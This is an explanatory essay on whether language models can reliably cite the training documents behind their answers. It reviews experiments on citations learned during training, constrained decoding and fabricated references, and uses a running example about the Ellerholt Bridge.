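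Inferred facts are a problem for self-citation even when only one document states them. An article on an obscure village might be the only one that gives the village's country, yet a model could guess the country from the village's name. A citation to that article would be correct, but the model would have given the same answer without training on the article. The only document that states a fact is therefore the causal origin of the model's answer only if the model couldn't have inferred the fact without it.

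For those facts, the design comes close to identifying the source reliably. If an answer disappears when a developer switches off one article's sink neurons, the article probably made the difference. Ghosal and colleagues suggest using the model this way but leave testing its reliability to future work. They also haven't tested much larger models, or whether the separation lasts through the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

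The design is less helpful for an overdetermined fact. Switching off one article approximates leave-one-out retraining, so it also gives an effect of zero, which is uninformative. Switching off all the articles that state the fact might fail too, because the fact could survive in the backbone if it has accumulated there, whereas a model retrained without those articles would not know it. The developers could instead treat the four bridge pages as one source, much as Ghosal and colleagues treated the seven *Harry Potter* books in a separate experiment, where removing the books' shared sink matched retraining without them. But the developers would need to know before training which documents belong together, and removing sources that don't match the original division remains an open problem.

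### Alternatives to a single citation

When a model cites "Valley Crossings" for the bridge's opening year, the citation does not show that this page was the model's only source or the first page to give the year.

Listing all four pages would show that there were several sources, but readers could mistake them for four independent pieces of evidence. B, C and D all took the year from A, so if A's writer misread a plaque, all four pages are wrong. The list would have to record which pages copied from which, and ordinary training doesn't teach a model that. A complete list is also impractical for a fact with hundreds of supporting documents, and a short one brings back the problem of choosing which to cite.

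If a developer wanted to divide a payment among publishers, Shapley values would at least add up to the whole amount and treat interchangeable documents equally, but copied pages would earn as much as the original. They would be of little use to a reader. With 230 interchangeable documents, each would get about 0.4% of the credit, and the reader would still not know which to open. The shares also don't show whether one document would have been enough for the model to learn the fact.

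For a widely repeated fact, it would be more accurate to state that many documents in the training data give this year and that "Valley Crossings" is one place to check it. This presents the page as a supporting document without claiming that the knowledge came from it. A developer with access to the training data could check the statement by searching for documents that give the year, though a count would not show how many were independent. The statement would be wrong for a unique fact that the model learned because of one document, and a single citation could then name the causal origin.

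## How models trained to cite link facts to document labels

Khalifa and colleagues built a corpus in which each fact appears in exactly one document, so a correct citation usually identifies the fact's causal origin. But it doesn't show how the model linked the fact to the document's label. The model may have learned the two as one piece of knowledge, or it may have learned the label as a separate association that it could also have learned from another document.

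Experimenters can test how closely a model links facts to document labels by changing the training and measuring answers and citations separately. If a fact and its label form one piece of knowledge, changes that help the model answer should usually help it cite, whereas if they are separate, one can improve while the other stays the same or gets worse. Such a split means that knowing the fact isn't enough to know the label, but it doesn't prove that the citations are wrong about the origin. A person can learn a fact and an author's name from the same page and later forget only the name.

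### One document for each fact

Khalifa and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on a corpus of 100,000 documents. Each document has about four sentences, such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams," and mixes facts about two to four imaginary people. Its label joins the first three letters of their surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". The model was trained on the corpus ten times over, using three versions of every document with the sentences in different orders. The researchers then taught it to give a label with each answer, using questions about half of the documents, and tested it on questions about the other half. This second stage did not include the test documents, so the model must have learned their labels in the first stage, along with the facts.

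When a label followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and gave the right label for 47.3% of its correct answers. Random guessing among 100,000 labels would almost never succeed, so the training did link facts to labels.

Part of the link could come from the surname in the question. To check, Khalifa and colleagues compared the model's ten most probable labels across 352,000 pairs of questions about different people with the same surname. The average overlap was 0.08, where 1 means identical lists, and they conclude that the model wasn't just matching surnames. But a model that only matched surnames could also pass this test. With 557 surnames and about three people per document, each surname appears in roughly 540 documents, and two lists of ten labels picked at random from those would have an overlap of about 0.01. Better evidence against surname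 matching is that it would produce the right label only about once in 540 attempts.

Replacing the surname labels with random eight-digit numbers removed the clue altogether. The model then gave the right label for 39.8% of its correct answers, down from 47.3%, but it answered 95.9% of the questions correctly, up from 88.8%. The extra correct answers could explain part of the drop if they concerned facts that were harder to cite, but they can't explain all of it. Even if the model had cited the wrong document for every extra answer, it would have cited the right one for about 43% of the rest, still below 47.3%.

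Khalifa and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble associating facts with digits than with pieces of names. Huang and colleagues found a much larger effect of the same kind when they trained a small model on scientific papers and asked it to name each paper from its full text. The model ranked the right label first for 53.3% of papers when the labels were titles, and for 2.0% when they were numbers based on topic. A model's ability to cite a document therefore depends heavily on how memorable the label is, which is unrelated to how the model learned the facts.

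The labels did improve the answers, though. Without any labels, TinyLlama answered only 80.9% of the questions correctly. Khalifa and colleagues conjecture that learning about sources grounds the model more firmly in its training data. But the digit labels improved the answers most even though they were harder to recall, so the benefit probably doesn't come from knowing the source.

### The text in front of the label

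The position of the label mattered even more than its form. When each document carried its label only once, at the end, the model still answered most questions correctly but cited poorly, even though each fact and its label came from the same document and the same training step.

The likely reason is a mismatch between what the model practised and what the test required. With the label at the end, training adjusts this probability:

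p(label | every sentence in the document)

A user who asks for a source needs a different one:

p(label | question and answer)

Raising the first doesn't necessarily raise the second. When a label follows every sentence, the first label in a document comes after a single fact, which is closer to the test conditions. Shuffling the sentences puts different facts in that first position, which may be why Khalifa and colleagues found that citations improved when they trained on shuffled copies.

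They also found that they could keep the single label at the end by training the model to recite the rest of the document from memory between its answer and the label. This restored reasonable citation accuracy. The model had therefore learned both the fact and the label, but it needed the rest of the text to connect them. A recited document is also better evidence of origin than a bare label, at least in this corpus, because the model can hardly recite a document it never trained on. For the Ellerholt Bridge, however, the model might begin with the year, continue with the wording of whichever page it remembers best, and cite that page.

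A model can also link a label to text from the wrong document. Training programs usually pack several short documents into one sequence, and unless the developer prevents it, the model can draw on earlier documents when it predicts the label of a later one. If a page about the Ellerholt Bridge came just before a page labeled "Alpine Cheeses", the model could learn to cite "Alpine Cheeses" for the bridge. In early trials, Khalifa and colleagues found that packing severely harmed citations, and they blamed such links. In all their later experiments, they prevented the model from drawing on other documents in the same sequence.

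They also copied facts into several randomly chosen documents, so that the model trained on each fact in more places. Answers improved, but the citation score stayed the same. This seems to separate answers from citations even more sharply, but it is hard to interpret because the score counts how often the model gives the label of one correct document, and they don't say whether another document containing the copied fact would also count. Suppose a fact appears in three documents, the model cites all three equally often, and only one counts as correct. The score would then exclude two thirds of the citations that support the answer, and it could stay flat even if the model had become better at citing. If all three counted, the copies taught the model the fact without making it better at citing the documents that contain it.

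### Why the label always exists

Models without this kind of training often invent references. In both studies, a separate program prevents this by restricting what the models can write, a technique called constrained decoding. The program stores the valid labels in a prefix tree, which branches wherever two labels begin to differ. At each step, it looks up which tokens could continue a valid label. It sets the log-probability of every other token to minus infinity, so the model can't choose any of them (*Vectorizing the Trie*, 2026).

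Suppose a user asks who designed the Ellerholt Bridge, which no training document states. Without constrained decoding, the model might give a probability of 0.999 to refusals and invented titles, 0.0006 to "Valley Crossings" and 0.0004 to "Coastal Railways". Constrained decoding allows only the two real labels, so the program prints "Valley Crossings". The user would see the same citation if the model had given that label a probability of 0.95. *WIDE* (2026) describes the same problem in search systems that generate the identifiers of documents or images, where the constraint forces a specific choice even when the query provides too little evidence for one.

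The constraint can also favor the wrong label. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a bias that arises when a program samples one token at a time. Suppose the only labels are "Valley Crossings" and "Stone Arches", and the model gives these probabilities:

| Label | First word | Second word, given the first | Whole label |
|---|---|---|---|
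| Valley Crossings | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Stone Arches | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The model assigns "Stone Arches" 60 times the probability of "Valley Crossings". But once the program has sampled "Valley", the only valid continuation is "Crossings", however low its probability. The program therefore prints the less probable label 60% of the time. Khalifa and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial labels and compares their total scores. This can avoid the error if the program uses the model's original probabilities and doesn't discard the more probable label too early.

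Constrained decoding still leaves the model 100,000 labels to choose from, so it doesn't explain the 47.3%. But because it allows only real labels, the existence of a citation is no evidence that the model learned anything about the document. A developer could preserve some of the lost information by recording how much probability the model gave to real labels before the constraint was applied, or by adding a label for "no source known".

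### Training on generated questions

Huang and colleagues used titles as labels for documents that included Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents. Their simplest method, passive indexing, adds the title to the end of each chunk of a document. With this training, Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, cited the right scientific paper only 2.4% of the time. When the title was placed after each fact instead, a method that had worked on the synthetic biographies, the model cited the right paper 2.5% of the time.

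In a separate experiment on the fictional documents, extra passes through the data didn't help the model name the document behind its answers. The share of documents it could name from a question and its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%, even though the share it could name when given the full text rose from 27.0% to 74.6%. As with TinyLlama, the model had learned labels that it couldn't use when it answered questions.

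In active indexing, a second language model writes extra training text from the documents. Some of it trains the link from source to fact, using questions about something in a document identified by title and answers that explain it. The rest trains the link from fact to source. The second model receives related passages from two to four documents and writes a question that requires several of them, with an answer that gives a title after each claim. The generated text totaled 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times as many as the original documents.

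The table shows results for the 7-billion-weight model. "None" means the model skipped training on labeled documents and went straight to the final stage, which teaches it to answer with citations.

| Documents | Answer score: none | Passive | Active | Correct citations: none | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 19.1 | 21.5 | 27.6 | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 11.5 | 14.5 | 17.6 | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% |
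| Scientific papers | 65.9 | 65.7 | 66.6 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| New fictional documents | 24.2 | 24.8 | 31.9 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Scores in different rows aren't directly comparable, because each set of questions has its own way of grading answers, and citation grading also varies. Within each row, active indexing gave much better citations than passive indexing. The largest gain, 30.2 percentage points, was on scientific papers.

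### Facts the model already knew

That gain is also the clearest sign that a model can learn a label without learning the fact from the labeled document. The model scored 65.9 on questions about scientific papers before training on any of the labeled papers. After active indexing it scored 66.6, while correct citations rose from almost none to about a third. Nearly all of its ability to answer these questions had come from its original pretraining or from a general grasp of science that let it guess well.

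The "none" column amounts to a retraining counterfactual for the whole labeled corpus. For scientific papers, the average answer would have been about as good without that corpus, so the labeled papers can't be the causal origin of most of the knowledge in those answers, at least not through the training that attached the labels. Because the answer score is an average of GPT-4.1's ratings, the model could have gained some facts and lost others with little change in the score, but the labeled papers are unlikely to have taught it much overall.

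Some of these papers may also have been in the model's original pretraining data, without the labels. A citation to one of them could then identify the true origin of the fact. But the model might instead have learned the fact from a textbook, a review article or a news story, and later training on the labeled paper would have taught it the same citation, so we can't tell from the citation which source the fact came from.

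Wikipedia raises the same problem, and the model had already memorised many of the labels too. Without any training on labeled documents, it got 20.0% of its Wikipedia citations right. Huang and colleagues point out that models memorise Wikipedia titles during pretraining, and that the title is often just the name of the thing in question. A model can therefore guess that the article "Marie Curie" gives her date of birth without having learned the date. In a preliminary test on trivia questions, a model with about a billion weights and no labeled training answered 34.7% correctly but cited the right Wikipedia article 59.6% of the time, so it must have cited the right article for many questions that it got wrong.

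Active indexing improved answers about Wikipedia articles and web pages, so the labeled training taught the model some facts or made them easier to recall. But the model's answer scores before this training were already about two thirds of its final scores. A developer who sees a correct citation to one of these documents can't tell whether the document taught the model the fact, made the fact easier to recall, or only added a title to a fact the model could already recall easily.

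### Newly written documents

The fictional documents are a fairer test because they were written after the model's pretraining had ended, so it couldn't have learned their facts earlier. Without labeled training, only 0.9% of its citations to them were correct. Active indexing did work on these new facts, raising the share to 24.4%. That was 22 points higher than with passive indexing, compared with a 30.2-point gain on the scientific papers. Llama-3.1-8B did better, with 36.2% of its citations correct.

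The answer scores are less reassuring, because the untrained model scored 24.2 on documents it had never seen and active indexing raised the score only to 31.9. Some answers were presumably easy to guess, and the grading was deliberately lenient. So even in this test, as with the inferred facts in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, some correct citations are probably to documents that made no difference to the answer.

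Since the labels here are titles, the model might also have guessed a suitable title from the topic. Huang and colleagues tested this in a model trained only on the fictional documents. They ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity to each question and its answer. The right title came first in fewer than 10% of cases and ranked 208th on average. The model's citations were correct 55.9% of the time when the right title ranked high, and 40.0% of the time when it ranked lowest, at 761st on average. Guessing from titles can't produce that accuracy, so the model had learned which documents contained which facts.

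But the model could name a fact's source without recalling the fact. In 6.2% of cases, it cited the right document but gave a wrong answer. When Huang and colleagues supplied the correct answer with the question, the model named the right document 66.4% of the time, compared with 54.2% when it worked from its own answer. The supplied answer would have helped little if the model knew the source only as part of its own knowledge of the fact. Instead, the model seems to have matched the text in front of it to a title, and to have done so more accurately when that text was correct.

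The opposite mistake also occurred. Asked when the last game of Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season took place, the model correctly answered 19 May 2023 but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen", which doesn't contain the date. The correct source was a fictional document, "Intramural Sports: A Growing Trend in Copenhagen". An exact date is hard to guess, so the model had very probably learned it from that document or from questions generated from it, but it based its citation on the city's name.

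The generated questions also make it harder to say where a model learned a fact. They restate the facts, so a model could learn a fact from them even if the developers had removed the original document just before training. The document would still be an indirect cause, because the second model wrote the questions from it. The second model may also add errors of its own. In one example from Huang and colleagues, it wrote that the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* aired in the 1950s and cited the Wikipedia article on the director Jack Arnold. The series began in 1971. A model that repeated this error would cite Wikipedia for a claim that the second model had probably made up.

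### When the fact and the label arrive together

A defender of self-citation can reply that prior knowledge doesn't matter when the labeled document is the first to state a fact. The model then learns the fact and the label from the same text in the same training step, and would have neither without that document. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) similarly describes markers embedded in training data as a way to trace an output's "causal origin". Huang and colleagues write that, after active indexing, reproducing a label "simultaneously evidences both data lineage and factual entailment".

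If a new fact appears in only one document and the model couldn't have guessed it, the reply is right that a correct citation names the causal origin, but wrong about why. Khalifa and colleagues trained their model on batches of 128 sequences, so every fact shared its training step with the labels of many unrelated documents, and the model didn't learn to cite those. When each document had a single label at the end, the fact shared a document and a training step with the right label, yet the model still cited poorly. Its citations improved when it practiced predicting the label from text that resembled the later answer.

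A model also doesn't learn a new fact and its label in a single event. TinyLlama trained on every fact about 30 times, over ten passes through three versions of each document, and later passes could keep teaching it the label after it had learned the fact. This isn't a problem here because all 30 exposures come from the same document, but in the bridge example the model had already learned the year from other pages.

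The formula that the survey uses has the same limitation. It chooses the source that is most probable given the output:

cited source = the s that maximises P(s | y)

Here y is the output text and s is a possible source. For the answer "1911", the formula could select "Valley Crossings" regardless of which page the model learned the year from, because the formula has no term for how the model learned it.

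These citations are therefore most reliable when the developers know that only the cited document could have taught the model the fact, which depends on the corpus rather than the training method. To test whether the citations carry any further information about the fact's origin, an experimenter would have to swap labels, so that the document that taught the model the fact no longer carries the label the model has learned to give.

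## What fabricated references show about how citations are produced

The models in the previous section could cite only real labels because constrained decoding blocked everything else. Chatbots usually work without that restriction, and when users ask them for references from memory, some of the papers they cite don't exist. A model can't have learned anything from a nonexistent paper, so invented references show how a model can construct a citation without a source document.

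### One field at a time

A reference is a series of fields, such as authors, year, title and journal. A model writes them in order, so the probability of the whole reference is a product:

p(reference | request) = p(authors | request) × p(year | request, authors) × p(title | request, authors, year) × p(journal | request, authors, year, title)

Each term in this product measures only how likely a field is given the topic, the citation format and the fields before it, not whether a paper with that combination of fields exists. After an author and a year, the format requires a title, and the model will usually write a plausible one whether or not it has learned a real one.

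Suppose ten real papers cover a topic, each with its own author, title and journal. A model has learned which names, titles and journals belong to the topic, but not which go together. After it picks an author, it has a one in ten chance of adding the right title and the same chance of adding the right journal. Only 1 in 100 of its references would match a real paper, although every author, title and journal would be real. If the model had learned the pairings well enough to get each one right 90% of the time, 81 in 100 would match.

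Niimi (2025) reports in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* that GPT-4.1 responded to a request for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique, by citing a 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The article does not exist, but the first words of its title, the journal and some of the authors' names come from real publications.

Models seem to produce citations only when a prompt calls for references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models questions on research topics without requesting sources, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser used a stricter rule for detecting citations in these answers than elsewhere, so it may have missed a few informal ones.

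### How closely the fields go together

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine models for references on 50 computer science topics and checked each field in the 108,000 results. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the most accurate model, got the title right in 40.2% of references, the year in 40.6%, the venue in 38.6% and the DOI (a permanent identifier) in 53.5%. It got the authors right in only 13.1%.

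All five fields were right in 8.0% of the references, compared with about 0.4% if the fields had been right or wrong independently of one another. When the author field was right, the other four were also right in about 61% of cases. The model probably learned some references whole, or nearly whole, and pieced together the rest, because it couldn't have produced this pattern by assembling every reference from separate parts.

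Chen and colleagues argue that errors in different fields of a reference arise separately inside the model. They trained simple classifiers to detect from the model's internal state whether a field was wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. However, each classifier was trained only on tokens from its own field, so one trained on names might fail on years simply because years are a different kind of text.

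Their attempt to change the errors directly gave a more mixed result. They found 224 neurons associated with wrong titles and made them four times as active. Title accuracy fell from 76.3% to 4.7%, but accuracy in every other field also collapsed. The later fields may depend on the title, or the collapse may be partly an effect of scoring, since a checker can't easily compare the authors or year of a paper whose title is unrecognisable. Each condition covered only about 100 references.

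### From near misses to outright inventions

Fabricated references vary in how much of them is invented. Naser collected 69,557 citations from the ten models, compared each one with scholarly databases, and scored its resemblance to the closest real record out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted citations scoring below 80 as hallucinated (invented) and divided these 29,028 citations into four categories. The last column of the table shows each category recalculated as a share of all the citations.

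| Category | Score | Share of hallucinated citations | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable real | 65–79 | 58.3% | 24.3% |
| Near miss | 50–64 | 31% | 12.9% |
| Distant chimera | 30–49 | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Outright fabrication | Below 30 | 6.0% | 2.5% |

A "probable real" citation probably refers to a real paper that narrowly missed the cutoff. A near miss is a corrupted version of a real title, a distant chimera only loosely resembles real work, and an outright fabrication resembles nothing in the databases.

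The largest category, "probable real" citations, hardly counts as hallucination. Another model searched the web for 75 of them and found that 71 were genuine. Leaving the category out lowers the overall hallucination rate from 41.7% to 17.4% and narrows the range across models from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%.

Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references rather than invent new ones. The scores support this only loosely, because they measure how closely a citation resembles a real paper, not how the model produced it. A citation with a perfect title but the wrong authors and year scores 60 and counts as a near miss. One with matching authors and year but a title only half similar to the real one scores 70 and counts as "probable real". In a large database, even an invented title may resemble that of a real paper that had no part in producing it.

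*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) sorts 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, and finds that 66 were made up in every detail. Outright invention looks much more common here, but the sample contains only fabricated citations, whereas more than half of those Naser calls hallucinated are probably real papers.

### References to well-known papers

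Niimi tested whether a model reproduces a reference more accurately when many other papers cite it. He asked GPT-4.1 to name five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper.

For references to real papers, Niimi scored how similar the model's text was to the true record. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. The midpoint of the rise was about 90 citations on a fitted curve, and near-perfect copies appeared from 1,248 citations upwards. Niimi couldn't observe how often each reference appeared in the training data, so citation count serves as a proxy.

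Niimi then checked seven fields separately in the 68 partly wrong references. Titles and first authors became more accurate even at fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Niimi calls this hierarchical memorisation, meaning that a model learns some fields of a reference with less repetition than others. But the experiment compared different papers in one trained model and didn't follow any reference through training.

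The accuracy of the year was unrelated to the citation count. Niimi suggests that the model estimates a year from when research on the topic was most active. A simpler explanation is that the year came from the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. The four references that Niimi analyses as representative errors are all dated 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022. The analysis also left out the 15 references with no errors, in which the year was always right.

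*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme effect of the prompt. Every reference Grok 4 Fast gave on artificial intelligence was invalid, and most combined parts of example papers in the prompt.

A model can confuse even a very well-known paper with similar ones. GPT-4.1 gave the correct authors and journal for a paper on generative adversarial networks that has 19,612 citations, but gave its title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Several surveys of the subject have similar titles. A strict check would reject this reference, yet the model had clearly learned much about the real paper. Wrong details therefore don't prove that a model has no real paper to draw on.

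### Asking the same question again

Detectives interview witnesses separately because invented stories tend to differ. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to references in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had six models each list 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and a web search found no match for 46.8% of GPT-4's. They then asked each model three times, in separate sessions, who had written each work it had listed, and measured how well the author lists agreed.

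The models tended to name the same authors each time for a real title but different authors for an invented one. For GPT-4, agreement between the answers distinguished real from invented titles with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing. Asking directly whether a title existed worked about as well for GPT-4, but less well for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model.

GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman all three times. Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The invented title was close enough to the real one that GPT-4 gave the same names each time.

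Naser found a similar pattern in whole references. References that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a real paper 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those it gave only once. Agreement between models was an even better sign that a reference was real. Of the titles given by three or more models, 95.6% were real, compared with 16.5% of those given by only one.

A stable answer shows that the model has learned a strong association between a title and its authors. It doesn't show where the association came from, and some invented references are stable too. Ben Williamson, a researcher and journal editor, describes in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) how an author cited him for a 2021 article, "Education governance and datafication", that he never wrote. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial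 Intelligence models?* summarises a study that describes this recurring citation as a predictable combination of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. As more papers print the reference, later models may learn it from them.

### How often models invent references

Error rates vary too much between tests for one figure to describe language models in general. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and counted a reference as invalid if its title matched no real work. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 95% for Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%. The smaller GPT-5-mini had a rate of 11.4% in Naser's test, which covered different topics and scored references differently.

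Access to a search tool reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for full references. With web search on, the models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references had no errors. Most errors were missing or partly correct fields, and only 1.8% of fields were fabricated. Accuracy was 92.7% for highly cited papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch think this gap suggests the models still rely heavily on memory, though new papers may also be harder to find by searching.

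A model can also compose the web addresses it cites. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the addresses cited by each of ten commercial systems didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Most of these pages probably never existed. The rate of such addresses was 10.7% for two research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. But the rate was 13.3% for Google's agent and only 3.5% for OpenAI's.

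Some invented references reach publication. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that four large collections would gain 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. They based the estimate on how far the share of untraceable titles had risen above its level before chatbots became common, not on a count of known fakes, and projected the trend from August to the end of the year. In August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for the social sciences.

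When an untraceable reference listed an author whom Zhao and colleagues could identify, that author had on average 68.8% more publications than those listed in comparable real references. A model would produce this pattern if it favoured names that often appeared with the topic in its training data.

### What an invented reference proves

An invented reference shows that a model can produce a complete, convincing citation without a real source behind it. A user therefore can't infer from how a citation looks that the model learned anything from the cited document. The label hypothesis would predict this, since under it the model fits a reference to the subject and the format.

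GPT-4.1 correctly cited a well-known paper on image recognition, including its title, venue, year and all twelve authors. Chance can't explain that, so the training data must have included text containing this reference. The same word-by-word process may produce both real and invented references, but when the reference is real, the process reproduces something the model has learned as a unit.

These experiments also test something slightly different from self-citation, because most of them asked for papers on a topic and none asked for the source of a fact the model had just stated. A model that invents half of a reading list could do better or worse at naming the source of one claim. It could also state a true fact and attach an invented reference, which would reveal nothing about the fact's causal origin in the training data.

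Even an accurate reference doesn't show where the model learned it. The model may have learned it from the paper itself, from the bibliographies of other papers, or from both. Niimi's results fit learning from bibliographies, since each citation adds another copy of the reference. But highly cited papers probably also have more copies and more discussion online, so citation counts can't show which source the model learned from.

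A mistake in a citation can sometimes show where a model learned it. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cite "AugMix: A Simple Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty under Data Shift". The real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty", and the wrong one may come from the citation button on a conference website. If a model gave the wrong title from memory, it very probably learned it from a bibliography or the website, because the paper itself has the right one.

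### A paper known only through bibliographies

*The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing, 2017) describes a reference to an article that doesn't exist. The publisher Elsevier made up the article, by Van der Geer and others, to show authors how to format a reference, and nearly 400 real articles went on to cite it. A model that gave this reference could have copied it exactly from its training data, so a failed search for a cited work doesn't prove that the model invented it.

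The harder case for self-citation is a real paper that the model may never have trained on. Suppose a historian called Hollis published an article on the Ellerholt Bridge in 1978 that says the bridge opened in 1911. Forty later articles repeat the year and cite Hollis. A model says the bridge opened in 1911 and cites Hollis (1978). At least four different sets of training data could lead to this answer.

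| Training data about the bridge | Origin of the year | Origin of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Hollis's article only | Hollis's article | Hollis's article |
| The forty later articles only | The later articles | Their bibliographies |
| Hollis's article and the forty later ones | Unclear | Unclear |
| A web page giving the year, and bibliographies that list Hollis without it | The web page | The bibliographies |

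The citation is correct in every row. Hollis's article exists and supports the year, and the model might well name it every time a user asks. But the first row is the only one in which the article is certainly the causal origin of what the model knows. In the second and fourth rows, the article isn't in the training data, so a developer who wanted to retrain the model without it would have nothing to remove. When all 41 articles are in the data, removing Hollis's would probably change neither the answer nor the citation.

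The second row is the most misleading because Hollis is the historical source, but the model learned from the later writers, along with any mistakes they made. If Hollis had written 1909, and one of them had misread it and the rest had copied the error, the model would cite Hollis for a year that isn't in the article.

An experimenter could create such a trace on purpose by printing one version of the title in Hollis's article and a slightly different one in the bibliographies. If a model were then trained on both, the version it cited would suggest where it had learned the reference, although it could still have learned the year elsewhere.

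## Whether a model's weights record where a fact was learned

A model that cites Hollis for the year the Ellerholt Bridge opened gives the same citation whether it learned the year from Hollis, later historians or a web page. The weights would differ between these cases because different documents changed them. If part of that difference remained as a readable trace of where the model learned the year, a developer could check the citation against that trace or train the model to base its citations on such traces.

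### What a training step leaves behind

With plain gradient descent, one step on a batch of b documents changes each weight by this amount:

change = −(η / b) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and each g is one document's gradient for that weight. The weight stores only the sum of the documents' contributions. If it rises by 0.03, page B may have raised it by 0.05 and a soup recipe lowered it by 0.02, or page B may have raised it by 0.01 and the recipe by 0.02. Later steps add thousands more totals to the same weight, with no record of which documents produced them.

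Still, training on each document changes billions of weights at once, in a pattern that depends on its text, so some evidence of the document can survive. Recording the source of a single fact would take little storage, since 29 bits are enough to identify one of the 365 million passages in the corpus that Chang and colleagues searched. But the training loss doesn't reward storing those bits. Any trace of the origin has to come from something that helps to predict text or that training leaves behind by accident.

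| Possible trace | What it could identify |
|---|---|
| Wording peculiar to one page | That document, if no other training document copies it |
| Other facts from the same page | A document, or a group of documents on the subject |
| A web address in the training text | Usually a website or type of source |
| The time of training | A period, and every document in it |

### Unusual wording and neighbouring facts

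Suppose only page B calls the bridge "the iron heron" and records the toll for a horse and cart. If a model reproduces either detail, it very probably learned it from B. That makes B a more likely source for the year too, but the model could still have learned the year elsewhere.

The model would have trouble using such clues itself, because it learns text in one direction. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, point out that models often can't give the line before a well-known line of the American national anthem. To study a way round this, they trained a small model on number sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. The model could get from 264 back to 155 with perfect accuracy, because the repeated 79 led from the end of the sequence back to the start.

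A title that recurs throughout a page could play the same role, but titles tend to appear in many contexts, and when n different continuations followed the repeated number, the model's accuracy in picking a particular one fell to about 1/n. A title that appears only once, above the text, helps the model even less to get from the year back to the page.

### Web addresses in the training text

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left the domain out for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 across ten tasks. A standard model averaged 55.7 after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

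The domains also affected the finished model's answers. On a test of common sense, the model got 60.9% right when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses also affected its answers, so the model had learned what kind of text goes with what kind of address.

The model had not necessarily learned anything about particular pages. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7, and they conclude that the addresses mainly serve to group documents by source. The largest groups, from the most common 0.2% of domains, contain more than 1,000 documents each and together make up about 42% of the documents.

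Gao and colleagues also left the addresses out of the loss, so training taught the model to predict text from an address but not an address from text. In principle, a program could turn this round with Bayes' rule:

p(address | text) ∝ p(text | address) × p(address)

One test would put each candidate source's web address before "The Ellerholt Bridge opened in 1911" and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the sentence. But a high probability might only mean that the sentence resembles the text of other pages on that site.

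In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with web addresses placed either before or after documents. When the address came after the document, the model was also trained to predict it. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text). Including addresses in either position made it easier for a probe to tell which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article. However, the probe read the activations while the model was processing the article itself, so the result shows that activations reflect a writer's style, not that they reveal where the model learned a fact.

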